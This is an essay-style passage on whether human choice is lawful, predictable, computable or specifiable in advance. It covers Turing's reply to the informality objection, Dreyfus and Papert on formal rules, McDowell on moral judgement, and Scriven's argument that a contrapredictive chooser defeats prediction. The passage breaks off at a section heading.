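# Is human choice algorithmic? Arguments that choice can be lawful and still not be predicted or specified in advance

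## Lawful, predictable, computable and specifiable: four claims about choice

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that a machine can carry out without judgement, and the question is whether some such list could reproduce what people choose. Someone can doubt this without placing the mind outside nature, because the word "algorithmic" covers several claims, and it is possible to accept one and reject another.

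A hospital nurse has been offered a post at a school and must answer by Friday. Her decision is lawful if laws of nature govern everything that happens in her brain and body while she makes up her mind. It is predictable if some person or machine could say on Monday what she will do on Friday, and be right by more than luck. Her choices are computable if some algorithm would correctly give her choice in this situation and every other she might face, even if nobody ever finds that algorithm. They are specifiable in advance if someone could write down, before the offers arrive, rules that settle what she will do in every case. One such rule might be that she will leave if the pay is a tenth higher and the journey is under forty minutes, unless her mother is ill.

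### Laws and determinism

A law of nature, as most scientists use the term, is a regularity that holds everywhere and at all times. Some philosophers think that laws make things happen. Others, following David Hume, think that laws only summarise what happens, and a few deny that exceptionless laws exist. It matters more for the nurse that a physical law may be universal or statistical, as the chapter *Statistical laws* explains, so an event can be lawful even if the laws give only its probability.

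Determinism is a stronger thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Determinism* defines it loosely: given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes the way things go thereafter. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write this as a formula:

U<sub>t</sub> = f<sub>L</sub>(U<sub>0</sub>)

Here U<sub>0</sub> is the state of the whole universe at some starting moment, U<sub>t</sub> is its state at a later time t, and f<sub>L</sub> is a "law-like" function that leads from the first to the second. Hellman (1981) points out in *Randomness and Reality* that without the restriction to law-like functions, any world would be deterministic, because a "theory" that merely listed everything that ever happens would yield every future event correctly. Bishop, in *Determinism and Indeterminism*, compares a deterministic system to a film,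 in which the same frames always follow a given starting frame.

Philosophers commonly say that determinism holds if any two possible worlds that agree on the past also agree on the future, but they have argued for decades over what "agree" means. *Deterministic Theories* (Halvorson, Manchak and Weatherall, 2026) proposes asking instead whether a scientific theory is deterministic, which can be settled mathematically. In the nurse's case, the question would be whether a correct physical theory, given the state of the universe on Monday, allows both a Friday on which she resigns and a Friday on which she stays.

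Determinism also differs from fatalism, which holds that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. In a deterministic world, Friday's outcome depends partly on how the nurse weighs night shifts against pay, and if she had weighed them differently, the outcome might have been different too.

### Algorithms and Turing machines

The mathematician Alan Turing gave the idea of an algorithm an exact form in 1936. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a finite table of instructions and an unlimited tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol in one square. The table lists what to write in the square, which way to move and which state to enter next, for each combination of symbol and internal state that it covers. The machine halts when the table has no instruction for its current combination.

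Most logicians accept Church's thesis, named after Alonzo Church, that some Turing machine can compute whatever an algorithm can compute. *Mechanism and Effective Computability* notes that giving the machine a larger alphabet, a wider view of the tape or a second tape does not enlarge the set of things it can compute. This is part of the support for the thesis, but the paper adds that such results cannot rule out a mechanical device of some quite different kind. The thesis is well supported, but nobody has proved it as a theorem.

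Computability is a property of functions, which pair inputs with outputs. For Friday's decision alone, an algorithm certainly exists. One program prints "leave", another prints "stay", and one of the two is right, although nobody may know which. An algorithm also exists for any finite list of situations, since a program can store the answers in a table. The claim that the nurse's choices are computable is therefore substantial only if it covers an unlimited range of situations or limits the size of the program.

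Determinism does not guarantee computability either. Suppes (1993), in *The Transcendental Character of Determinism*, uses the Turing machine as an example. Its table fixes every step, and there are no measurement errors. Yet Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every machine and every starting tape, whether the machine will eventually halt, though one can often settle the question for a particular machine. This result is a weaker objection to forecasting ordinary decisions than it may seem, because it concerns machines that might run for ever. Running a machine for a million steps shows whether it halts within that limit, and a decision with a deadline is more like this case.

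### Laplace's intelligence and two kinds of prediction

The best-known picture of a predictable universe comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In an 1814 essay on probability, he imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and can analyse all these data. To this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

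Laplace's passage combines two ideas that Longley (2006) separates in *On the calculating power of Laplace's demon (Part I)*. The first is that only one course of events can follow from a given state. The second is that there is some way to work out which one. Laplace could slide from the first to the second because he had given the intelligence he imagined unlimited knowledge and skill.

He also did not say whether the intelligence is inside or outside the universe. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish external prediction, by an observer outside the universe who knows its initial state and its laws, from embedded prediction, by something inside the universe, such as a person or a computer. An embedded predictor's forecast is itself a physical event, with causes and effects. On their account, determinism guarantees that external prediction is possible, but not that embedded prediction is. The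 philosopher Wilfrid Sellars drew nearly the same distinction in the 1960s. *On the Empirical Significance of Pure Determinism* (1978) quotes a passage in which he contrasts "epistemic" predictability, by a predictor in the system, with "logical" predictability, which means only that a description of the later state follows from a description of the earlier one. Sellars allowed that one could call the second a misuse of the word. That objection is reasonable, because no one will ever make an external prediction, and saying that one is possible comes close to restating that determinism is true.

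Anyone who might actually forecast the nurse's choice is embedded in the same universe as the nurse, and can take only so many measurements and store only so many digits. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, finds an obstacle that would remain even without these limits. However many facts about the past a predictor collects, Newton's laws still permit a universe that contains all those facts and another body whose pull changes what happens next. The facts determine the future only together with the statement that nothing else exists, and no observation from inside the universe can establish that statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who looks up at night, notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a little longer. If the starlight entered the solar system only a day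 earlier, a complete survey of the solar system a month before would have missed one of the causes of her decision.

This argument rules out certainty, but it is compatible with a great deal of successful forecasting. Astronomers can predict where Jupiter will be next year without surveying the universe, and they can safely ignore the gravitational effect of their own calculations on the planet. People are harder to predict in at least one way, because a person may hear the forecast and do the opposite. Rummens and Cuypers base a separate argument against embedded prediction on this possibility.

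Deterministic behaviour can be unpredictable, so the fact that nobody can predict what people will do does not show that human behaviour is not deterministic. *Determinism, Laws, and Predictability in Principle* (Boyd 1972) traces arguments from unpredictability to two assumptions, that a deterministic system must have deterministic laws and that such laws make events predictable "in principle". Boyd rejects both. Rejecting the first is more radical, since the usual definitions of determinism include laws, but the argument fails even if only the second is false. If friends cannot guess what the nurse will do, that does not show that the causal order is broken. Nor would a correct guess show that it is deterministic, since parts of a world with real chance in it could still be highly regular. Bishop accordingly treats predictability as neither necessary nor sufficient for a deterministic law.

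### Chaos and quantum chance

Physics offers two well-studied reasons why a lawful process may be unpredictable. One is chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Suppes explains it with a simple rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so that 2/3 becomes 1/3, then 2/3 again. In binary, each step moves every digit one place to the left and discards the first. Someone who knows the starting number to twenty binary digits therefore has no known digits left after twenty steps. An initial error of one part in a million doubles with each step, and after twenty steps it is as wide as the whole interval.

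Real systems can behave in the same way. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reduced the motion of a fluid heated from below to three short equations and found chaos in them, which suggested that weather might be unpredictable even from excellent observations. Even a pendulum can be chaotic if something drives it back and forth with a period slightly longer than its own. Chaos is compatible with determinism because each exact starting state still has exactly one future, as Bishop stresses. Prediction fails because nobody can measure a starting state exactly.

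The other reason is quantum mechanics. On the standard reading, even the fullest possible description of a radium atom does not determine when it will decay. The theory gives only the probability, though a very accurate one, that the atom will decay within a given time. Physicists still disagree about whether this chance is in nature or only in the description. In 1952 David Bohm published a deterministic version of the theory, in which every particle has a definite position and an additional equation fixes its path. The "many-worlds" reading is also deterministic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bohm's version does not yet offer an alternative to the field theories of modern particle physics. The dispute changes little for prediction, because Bohm's theory gives the same observable probabilities and so does not help anyone predict when an atom will decay.

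Observation may be unable to settle such disputes. Suppes concludes from theorems about chaotic systems that some processes fit a deterministic description and a chance description equally well, however many observations one makes. That conclusion is contested, and much depends on how precise and frequent the observations are. If a ball bounces for ever on a billiard table with a round obstacle in the middle, a record of which quarter of the table it occupies every thirty seconds will look random, but a record of its position to within two centimetres every tenth of a second will not. Records of what people choose resemble the first kind, so they are poor evidence about whether any part of the process that produces those choices is random.

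### Four systems compared

The four claims come apart in quite ordinary things.

| System | Lawful | Predictable | Computable | Specifiable in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum clock | Yes | Yes, until it runs down or breaks | Yes | Yes |
| Weather | Yes | For days ahead, not for months | Yes, for a model with a given starting state | Yes, as equations that cover every starting state |
| Single radium atom | Yes, under statistical laws | Not the moment of decay | The chance of decay; on the standard reading, not the moment | Only the chances |
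| Trained image classifier | Yes | Yes, by running a copy | Yes | Not before training |

The clock satisfies all four because small disturbances in it stay small, and its maker can say in advance where the hands will be at any hour. The weather fails only on prediction, because forecasters never have the exact starting state. Physicists have written down the equations for moving air, and computers can work through them. The atom also obeys laws, but if the standard reading of quantum mechanics is right, nothing about the atom beforehand corresponds to the moment of decay, so an algorithm has nothing to compute that moment from.

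Engineers build the image classifier, a program that labels photographs, by supplying labelled examples and a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program's labels match. Nobody writes the rules by which it tells a cat from a dog or could have stated them before the training ran. Yet the finished program is an algorithm, and anyone with a copy can get its answer for any picture. A brain might well be sensitive like the weather and lack written rules like the classifier, and its choices could still be computable.

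People who want human choice to escape prediction sometimes appeal to randomness in atoms. *Statistical Determinism* describes the standard objection to libertarianism, the view that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false. The objection is that indeterminacy is mere randomness, which is not enough for free will. Suppose a random event in the nurse's brain decides whether she leaves or stays on Friday. Her reasons were the same either way, so they do not explain why she left, and she is no more the author of the result than if she had tossed a coin. Hume went further and held that freedom requires the same causes to have the same effects. The standard objection still leaves open that a choice involving some chance could be the person's own. Unpredictability is not a mark of freedom either. Rummens and Cuypers observe that a simple machine can be unpredictable, and that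 a man who helps his neighbour mend a shed, just as someone said he would, is no less free for it.

Compatibilism is the view that people can choose freely, and can deserve praise or blame for what they do, even if determinism is true.

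## A complete rule book for conduct: Turing's argument and Dreyfus's objection

The nurse's rule about pay, travel and her mother's health would fail as soon as something came up that it didn't cover, such as a rumour that the school will close within a year. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) examined an argument that uses such failures to conclude that people are not machines, which he called the "argument from informality of behaviour". It is the eighth of nine objections in the paper, which asks whether a digital computer could answer typed questions so well that a questioner would often mistake it for a person.

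His example is a driver who stops at red lights and goes at green ones. If a fault lights both together, the driver may decide that stopping is safest, but this decision may cause some further difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for those that arise from traffic lights. He objected to what people inferred from this. He doubted that anyone puts the argument quite so baldly, but he thought that it comes to the following:

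1. Anyone who ran his life by a definite set of rules of conduct would be no better than a machine.
2. Nobody has such a set of rules.
3. So people cannot be machines.

### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

The conclusion does not follow. Suppose the nurse will leave the hospital if she inherits a fortune, but she inherits nothing. She may still leave, because the school pays better. Similarly, the first premise describes one way of being a machine, and the second shows only that people are not machines in that way. Turing called this error an "undistributed middle", a term from the theory of syllogisms, though logicians would now usually call it denying the antecedent. The argument would be valid if every machine followed rules of conduct, but a pendulum clock is a machine and has none.

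Turing suspected that people miss the slip because they confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts such as "stop if you see red lights", which a person can be conscious of and act on. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, and his example is that a man will squeak if you pinch him. A rule of conduct still stands when a driver breaks it, whereas a supposed law of behaviour that someone broke would turn out not to have been a law. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) describes this as a contrast between norms and regularities, or between how people ought to behave and how they do.

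The argument becomes logically sound in form if it refers to laws of behaviour instead of rules of conduct. Laws of behaviour govern every machine, so if no complete set of such laws governed people, people would not be machines. Turing accepted this inference, but nobody can establish its premise. One awkward traffic light is enough to show that a rule book is incomplete, but a puzzling action doesn't show that no law governs it, since an undiscovered law would leave observers just as puzzled. Scientists look for laws by observation, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which they could say they had searched enough.

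The broken traffic light is therefore evidence that choices cannot be specified in advance, at least by rules people could follow, but it is not evidence that no laws govern them. Whether choices are computable is a separate question. Turing thought that a body governed by laws would be some sort of machine, but not necessarily a "discrete-state machine", which jumps from one definite state to another as a digital computer does. He wrote that the nervous system is certainly not one, because a small error about the size of a nerve impulse may make a large difference to the size of the next.

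He expected a digital computer to be able to imitate such a system without predicting it. Suppose a continuous calculating machine gives slightly variable answers when asked for the value of π. A digital computer could pick at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with a 55 per cent chance of 3.14 and smaller chances of the rest, and the questioner would not know which machine was answering. A program might likewise make choices that a nurse could plausibly make, without predicting what this nurse will do on Friday.

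### A program that observers could not work out

Turing used a small program he had set up on the computer at Manchester to show that a failed search for laws proves little. The program used only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another number within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for an untried number. If observers could always find the laws a machine follows, they should be able to make such predictions within a reasonable time, and he suggested a thousand years.

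Not every program would serve his purpose. The rule "multiply by 5, add 3, keep the remainder after division by 16" gives 8, 11, 10, 5 if we start from 1 and feed each answer back in. An observer who suspects a rule of this general form and can choose the inputs needs only four of them to work it out. The inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 3, 8, 13 and 2. The first three answers start at 3 and rise by 5 each time, so the rule multiplies by 5 and adds 3. Without the division, the fourth answer would be 18. It is 2, which is 16 less, so the divisor is 16.

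Repeating the steps before giving an answer would not hide the rule. Applying it twice is the same as multiplying by 9, adding 2 and taking the remainder after division by 16, and a thousand repetitions also reduce to one multiplication and one addition, followed by the same remainder step. Even an observer who didn't know the form of the rule could try all sixteen inputs and record the answers.

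Such a table is impractical for sixteen-figure numbers. At one reply every two seconds, the observer could try about 16 billion of them in a thousand years, fewer than one in 500,000. The observer would have to find a pattern, and a programmer can make patterns very hard to find by alternating different kinds of steps. The program might add a secret number, replace each digit according to a table, shuffle the digits, and repeat these steps many times. Changing one digit of the input then changes the whole output in a way that looks random.

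Many ciphers work like this. *Turing's Mystery Machine* (2019) suggests that the Manchester program simulated a type of cipher device, perhaps in connection with Turing's postwar work for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Turing gave few clues about how the program worked, so nobody can try modern code-breaking on it.

The observers in Turing's example see only inputs and outputs, whereas anyone with the program could predict every reply by running a copy. Neuroscientists are in between, because they can look inside a brain but have no listing of its program. Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017), in *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, point out that measurements taken inside a running computer or a brain narrow down the calculations it might be performing. They also credit Turing with a wager that a complete mathematical description of the mind would take well over a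 thousand years. Turing made no such wager in the 1950 paper, where the thousand years is the time he allows for observing a discrete-state machine. Copeland and Proudfoot (2023), in *Turing's Wager?*, warn of a recent myth about what the program can support. It does support the modest claim that a thing can follow exact laws that observers fail to find, which is all the reply to the informality argument needs.

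### Dreyfus on formal rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this reply took too much for granted. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he accepted that a lack of rules for what a person should do does not show that nobody could find rules for what the person will do. But he asked why the burden of proof should fall on those who doubt that the second set of rules exists. In his view, Turing and later researchers in artificial intelligence relied on an "epistemological assumption" that formal rules can describe all behaviour that is not arbitrary, and that a computer can use those rules to reproduce it.

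The assumption does not require people to have the rules in their heads. A cyclist who shifts her weight to keep her balance rides along curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. She is not following this rule consciously, and Dreyfus sees no reason to suppose that she follows it unconsciously. Similarly, differential equations describe how the planets move, but the planets do not solve them.

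Dreyfus agrees that the nervous system obeys physical and chemical laws, and that a digital computer could in principle solve the equations for it. This comes close to granting that people's movements are computable. But he denies that the success of physics gives any reason to expect the kind of program researchers wanted. A computer solving those equations would work on facts about ions and voltages, while the researchers wanted a program that worked on chess positions, sentences and street scenes.

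Dreyfus also doubts that anyone could carry out the physical calculation. He cites H. J. Bremermann's estimate that no system can process more than 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> bits per second for each gram of its mass, which would limit a computer as heavy as the Earth to fewer than 10<sup>92</sup> bits in a billion years. But he doesn't say how much processing simulating a brain would require, so the limit alone does not rule out such a simulation.

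His main argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein and is about applying rules. A driver who means to stop at red lights has to know which lights count. Brake lamps, shop signs and signals for the next lane do not. She could add a rule that only signals above her own lane count, but then she has to know which lane is hers where roadworks have moved the markings. If every rule needs another rule for applying it, she can never begin. Since people do drive, the regress must stop somewhere. For Wittgenstein, it stops wherever the rule's meaning is clear enough for the purpose. Dreyfus argues that in a computer it can stop only at data that need no interpretation, such as holes in a punched card.

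Turing had already explained how a machine avoids the regress. Engineers build the part of a computer that he calls the control so that it necessarily carries out the instructions in the right order, and it needs no rule for obeying rules. Dreyfus quotes this passage and does not contest it, but he asks whether anything that starts from such bare data could ever cope with ordinary situations.

In one of Dreyfus's examples, someone says "The idea is in the pen" in a conversation about promising authors. The sentence is odd, but people understand it. A machine with rules about which objects fit into fountain pens, playpens and pig pens could only reject the sentence or guess, because "programmed behavior is either arbitrary or strictly rulelike". In another example, someone betting on a horse notices in the obituary column that the jockey's mother died yesterday, and changes the bet. A machine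 would have to store that fact among countless others and test them for their bearing on the race. It would never finish testing them all, and if it left some out it might miss the one that mattered.

Dreyfus thinks people escape this difficulty because their bodies, needs and purposes make certain things stand out before they begin to reason. He concludes that behaviour can be orderly without formal rules, and that some behaviour has to be orderly in this way. The example is again traffic regulations, this time borrowed from Wittgenstein. They permit some actions and forbid others, but nobody expects them to prescribe every movement of every driver, and it is hard to imagine an ideal set that did.

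### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, had already answered earlier papers in which Dreyfus made several of these arguments. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) scathingly criticizes Dreyfus's knowledge of programming. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and Papert arranged a game in which a program by Richard Greenblatt beat Dreyfus soundly.

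Papert's more lasting complaint is about two fallacies. The "unthinkable fallacy" is to declare a procedure impossible because one cannot think how to carry it out. Dreyfus had argued that a computer could not work out words from their context, because the context also depends on the words and each would have to be settled before the other. Papert answers that one might as well call the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99 insoluble, because each unknown depends on the other. The "superhuman human fallacy" is to compare machines with a person who never misses anything. A machine that ignores some facts about a horse race will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human, but most humans will too.

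He also describes a thought experiment about the search for rules. A computer in a sealed case is sorting cubes into two stacks, and nobody has a copy of its program. Observers who try to state its criterion will easily find approximate descriptions, but may never find out exactly how it decides what is a cube and which cubes go on the left. Even if they had the program, they would see lines like "MOVEM FOO BAR" rather than "if six edges are seen". An observer who did not know what was inside might claim that no program could simulate a computer.

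The cube-sorter shows for concepts, as the Manchester program does for numbers, that people may fail to state the criterion behind a piece of behaviour even when a program produces it. Papert admitted that he could not show a program that recognised family likenesses or used the word "game" as people do. He argued only that Dreyfus had given no good reason to think such programs impossible.

### McDowell on what a good person knows

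Dreyfus was mainly concerned with skill and understanding, but John McDowell reached a similar conclusion about moral judgement. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) argues that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and that this sensitivity is a form of knowledge. If this knowledge could be stated as general principles, one could explain each good decision as a deduction from a principle and a fact about the case.

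McDowell thinks no such statement is available. However carefully someone wrote the code, there would be cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong even to her, and not necessarily because she had changed her mind. Part of his reason is that considerations can combine in unlimited ways. A kind person attends to other people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that someone has a right, even if respecting it will upset someone else. A woman who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend has seen the friend's trouble as the fact that matters. A ranking of her concerns would explain why, but McDowell denies that anyone could write such a ranking in advance for every situation in a life.

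A defender of codes could instead defend rules that only list what counts for or against an action and leave the weighing to judgement. McDowell would object even to this for some cases. He holds that a courageous person does not weigh danger against duty, and that in the right circumstances the danger is no longer a reason to run away. Even a correct list without weights would not settle what anyone will choose.

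McDowell uses Wittgenstein's example of a person who has learnt to "add 2" to challenge the idea that consistent judgement must rest on some rule, whether or not anyone can state it. The person writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1,000, then continues 1,004, 1,008, and thinks he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both the ordinary rule and this one. McDowell accepts our confidence that this won't happen, but argues that it rests on shared human responses to what is similar to what, and that an inner rule adds nothing to it. Pupils learn from a few examples and some surrounding talk, then go on to new cases by themselves. Their success would be harder to explain if they had to guess a universal formula from so little.

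This argument is about reasons and correctness. McDowell allows that a physiological mechanism might give scientists good grounds for expecting one series of movements rather than another. Moral knowledge could therefore be impossible to codify even if behaviour follows laws, and McDowell does not argue that a brain's output is uncomputable.

### Trained networks as a test

When Dreyfus and Papert argued, programmers usually wrote programs line by line. Neural networks, which include most of today's image classifiers, are algorithms whose rules nobody wrote. Training adjusts their weights, the numbers by which each unit multiplies its inputs. The unit then adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum.

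Turing expected something like this. He proposed building a simple "child" machine and teaching it, and said its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside. To readers who wondered how a machine's rules could change, he replied that the rules changed by learning are of a more modest kind than the fixed rules that govern the machine. In a network, the weights correspond to the rules that change. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) quotes his remark that arranging a machine's experiences so that it built itself into a form planned in advance would be "a gross form of cheating".

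*Can I say, now machines can think?* (2023) applies this to the faulty traffic light and argues that a trained machine may act suitably in circumstances that no code of conduct defined. Language models, which are networks trained on text, give the clearest evidence. They can explain what "The idea is in the pen" means in a conversation about authors, although nobody wrote a rule for that sense of "in". Their input consists of numbers that stand for fragments of text, which is the kind of determinate data that Dreyfus thought inadequate. Their weights, already adjusted by training, act on the sentence and its surroundings together, so the models do not go through a store of facts and test each one for relevance.

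This refutes the claim that a digital computer, working by exact steps on data without context, must either follow a rule for the case or guess blindly. It also removes the regress as an objection to machines. Dreyfus did allow that a neural net might conceivably recognise patterns such as melodies, but he presented his conclusion as a limit on digital computers, and today's networks run on digital computers.

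The informality objection survives in newer forms. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) finds traces of it in critics' claim that artificial systems cannot interpret research material because human voices and actions are too quirky and unpredictable. The paper replies, in Turing's spirit, that tests should decide whether the results are good enough for the task. That is the right reply to a claim about performance, but it would not answer McDowell's point that good performance so far leaves open what counts as going on correctly. If a network is trained on the even numbers up to 1,000, nothing in its training data rules out 1,004 as the next number, and it is people who judge whether it has continued the series correctly.

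Networks also reproduce much intelligent behaviour, as the second part of the epistemological assumption requires, without the descriptive rules required by the first. Their weights are rules only in the sense that they fix an output for every input. The weights are not stated in terms of friends, promises or red lights, and nobody could act on them as Turing's driver acts on a precept. Researchers have found readable rules in some small networks, but a network can work without them. The same may be true of people. Networks trained on records of human choices can predict further choices even though no one has stated the choosers' rules. Unless living things do something that no algorithm does, a brain could run an algorithm that has no readable version.

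Counting the possibilities shows how this could happen. Suppose only ten yes-or-no facts about a job offer matter to the nurse. There are then 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, different offers, and 2<sup>1024</sup> possible patterns of accepting and refusing them. Fewer than 2<sup>1000</sup> rules can be written in under 1,000 binary digits, or about twenty words of English, so fewer than one pattern in 16 million has a rule that short. A computer could reproduce any of the other patterns from a table of 1,024 answers, but the nurse would not recognise the table as her reasons. Her own pattern is no doubt far more orderly than one picked at random, so she may have a short rule after all, but the lawfulness or computability of her choices doesn't guarantee that she does.

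## A chooser who does the opposite of what is predicted

A table of 1,024 answers might match every choice the nurse would make if left alone, yet be wrong once she read it. She might see "leave" in the table, resent being so predictable, and stay. The philosopher Michael Scriven turned this possibility into a proof that even a predictor with all the relevant knowledge cannot predict certain choices.

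Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, started from forecasts that fail because people learn of them. If an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record, the driver can infer that the agent expects another crash. The driver may then drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong. Scriven called a person "contrapredictive" if she values surprising the predictor more than anything she could gain by choosing on the merits. He thought this common "in cards, business, love, and war".

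Such a person could toss a coin. With n options and a fair randomising device, the predictor will be right only once in n times. Scriven applied this to nuclear war. Suppose that missile defences concentrated on one city have a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack on it. If the attacker picks at random between New York and Los Angeles, the defender's chance is half of that, or 37.5 per cent. With five possible targets, it falls to 15 per cent. But Scriven was more interested in a chooser who works out what the predictor expects and then does something else. If surprise is worth u to her, she gains u/n over tossing a coin, because the predictor is no longer right even once in n times.

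### Scriven's proof

The predictor, P, has some information about the chooser, C. Scriven counts laws, generalisations and forecasting skills as part of this information, as well as data. He then sets three conditions:

1. C must take one of at least two options, could take any of them, and chooses rationally.
2. C wants to falsify any forecast that P makes. More exactly, the value she puts on doing something unpredicted is greater than the difference between her best and worst options.
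3. C knows what information P has, and can work out what it implies about her choice before she has to choose.

Suppose the nurse's manager is P, and that leaving is worth 10 to her and staying 6. Surprising him is worth another 5, which is more than the difference of 4, so she does better by doing the opposite of what he expects. If he expects her to leave, she gets 11 by staying and 10 by leaving. If he expects her to stay, she gets 15 by leaving and 6 by staying.

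The proof works by contradiction. Assume that the manager's information correctly implies that she will leave. The manager is rational and accepts the information, so he predicts that she will leave. She has the same information and can repeat his reasoning, so she knows what he predicts and therefore stays. This contradicts the assumption that she will leave. The same reasoning applies if his information implies that she will stay. Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false forecast, in which case some of the information is false, or no forecast at all.

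Keeping the forecast secret would not help the manager, because she can work it out without being told. Scriven considered this the new part of his argument. Psychologists already knew that telling people a forecast can spoil it, but he wrote that "secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

The manager cannot predict the nurse's choice by working out what his information implies and then predicting the opposite. The rule "predict the opposite" would be part of his information, so the nurse could apply it too. However often he reverses himself, she needs to know only his final prediction. Predicting percentages does not help him either. If he concludes that she accepts 70 per cent of offers of a certain kind, she can accept 30 per cent. He might guess correctly, but Scriven does not count a lucky guess as a prediction, since nobody could have had confidence in it beforehand.

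The nurse's sister is better placed to predict her choice. If the sister knows what the manager expects and the nurse has only two options, she can infer what the nurse will do, unless the nurse also wants to surprise her and knows what she knows. Even then, the nurse cannot prove them both wrong if one predicts "leave" and the other "stay". Scriven accepts that a chooser with n options can prove at most n − 1 forecasters wrong, though he held, against Herbert Simon, that a single rich contrarian could upset a published election forecast.

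Scriven also offered to prove by experiment that he could do the opposite of any prediction announced to him. A predictor guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and tells him, and he turns the other way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said, so the chance that none of ten guesses matches is 1 in 1,024. The experiment establishes very little, as Scriven half admitted when he called it "a fairly trivial feat" to respond to one instruction with the opposite movement.

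The third condition is much harder to meet. A manager who has secretly read the nurse's letters may predict her correctly, because the nurse will base her calculation on the wrong file. Scriven replies that the nurse can employ observers of her own, and that a predictor who acts on secret information tends to give it away. He also advises such a predictor to save the information until there is a great deal to gain, and so concedes that real predictors can often correctly predict real contrarians.

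### Explained afterwards but not predicted

Scriven thought that such a choice still has a cause. Once Friday has passed, anyone can explain that the nurse stayed because she worked out that the file gave grounds to predict she would leave, and she wanted to prove her manager wrong. He took determinism to be the claim that such exact explanations exist. If determinism meant instead that someone could always infer the event beforehand, he thought his proof showed it to be false.

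The manager cannot use the same explanation on Monday. If he adds to his file that the nurse has read it and means to defy it, she will know about the addition, and he can no longer predict her choice from the longer file. Scriven compared this with Kurt Gödel's theorem that certain formal systems always leave some formula unproved, however much one strengthens them. More knowledge about a person makes some new predictions possible, but under Scriven's conditions it also makes other new ones impossible. He expected psychology to resemble geology, which explains many particular events but predicts only broad outlines.

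Rummens and Cuypers object that Scriven confuses external prediction with embedded prediction. He may have shown that, under the three conditions, the manager cannot deduce what the nurse will do, but the nurse's action might still follow from full information about the two of them and their surroundings.

### Lewis and Richardson on who can finish

If the facts determine what the nurse will do, and she and her manager both know those facts and reason perfectly, it is puzzling that the manager cannot predict her choice. Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, trace the puzzle to an unstated premise about how much calculation the nurse and the manager can each do.

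A failed forecast matters to Scriven's thesis only if the predictor was as good as possible. If he was careless or ran out of time, his failure shows only that he was not up to the task. So he must know all the relevant facts and laws, make no errors, and have enough time to finish the calculation. Scriven did not state these requirements, although he set corresponding ones for the chooser. Lewis and Richardson suggest it had not occurred to him that it might be impossible for the predictor and the chooser to both meet their requirements at once.

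The nurse and the manager each have to calculate what the other will do, so the longer one calculates, the more the other has to calculate. Suppose each needs one hour more than the other spends. If she spends five hours, he needs six, but if he spends six, she needs seven, and no pair of times is enough for both. Suppose instead that each needs ten hours plus half of whatever the other spends. Then twenty hours each is enough, since ten plus half of twenty is twenty. Scriven's proof requires that some pair of amounts of calculation be enough for both to finish, as in the second case. Lewis and Richardson call this requirement the Compatibility Premise.

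The proof fails without that premise. If the manager finishes and the nurse does not, she never learns the forecast and cannot deliberately defy it, so he succeeds. If he does not finish, he can only guess. His failure is then due to an incomplete calculation, and a faster predictor might have succeeded.

Lewis and Richardson "can find no reason whatsoever to accept" the premise. They add that it leads to Scriven's conclusion, and that this is itself a convincing reason to reject it. That second point would hardly persuade a follower of Scriven, because it assumes that his conclusion is wrong. But the proof is Scriven's, so he needed to support the premise, which is not a natural one. Anyone who has to follow every step of another person's reasoning and then draw a conclusion from it would usually expect to finish after that person.

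Lewis and Richardson think the premise is easy to miss because the sentence "both can do enough calculation to finish" has two meanings. It may mean that for any chooser there could be a predictor with enough calculating power, and that for any predictor there could be a chooser with enough. They accept both claims. But the sentence may also mean that a single predictor and a single chooser could both have enough when they face each other, which is the Compatibility Premise.

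Lewis and Richardson grant that for any predictor, there could be some chooser whom it cannot predict. Scriven wanted to show that a single chooser defeats every predictor. This stronger conclusion does not follow from the weaker one, just as the fact that every whole number has a larger one does not imply that some whole number is larger than all the rest. If only the weaker conclusion holds, there may be no limit to how predictable any particular person could become. A better predictor would always be possible, although another chooser who could defeat it would be possible too.

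Scriven could try to avoid the Compatibility Premise by supposing that the chooser has no limit and puts off her decision until she has finished calculating. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then be unlimited too, and neither would stop before finishing. If either finished, the other could then finish as well, and the premise would be true. So if the premise is false, both must calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson do not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle, and it would be of no use to someone who has to decide by a deadline.

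### A forecast revealed at a fixed time

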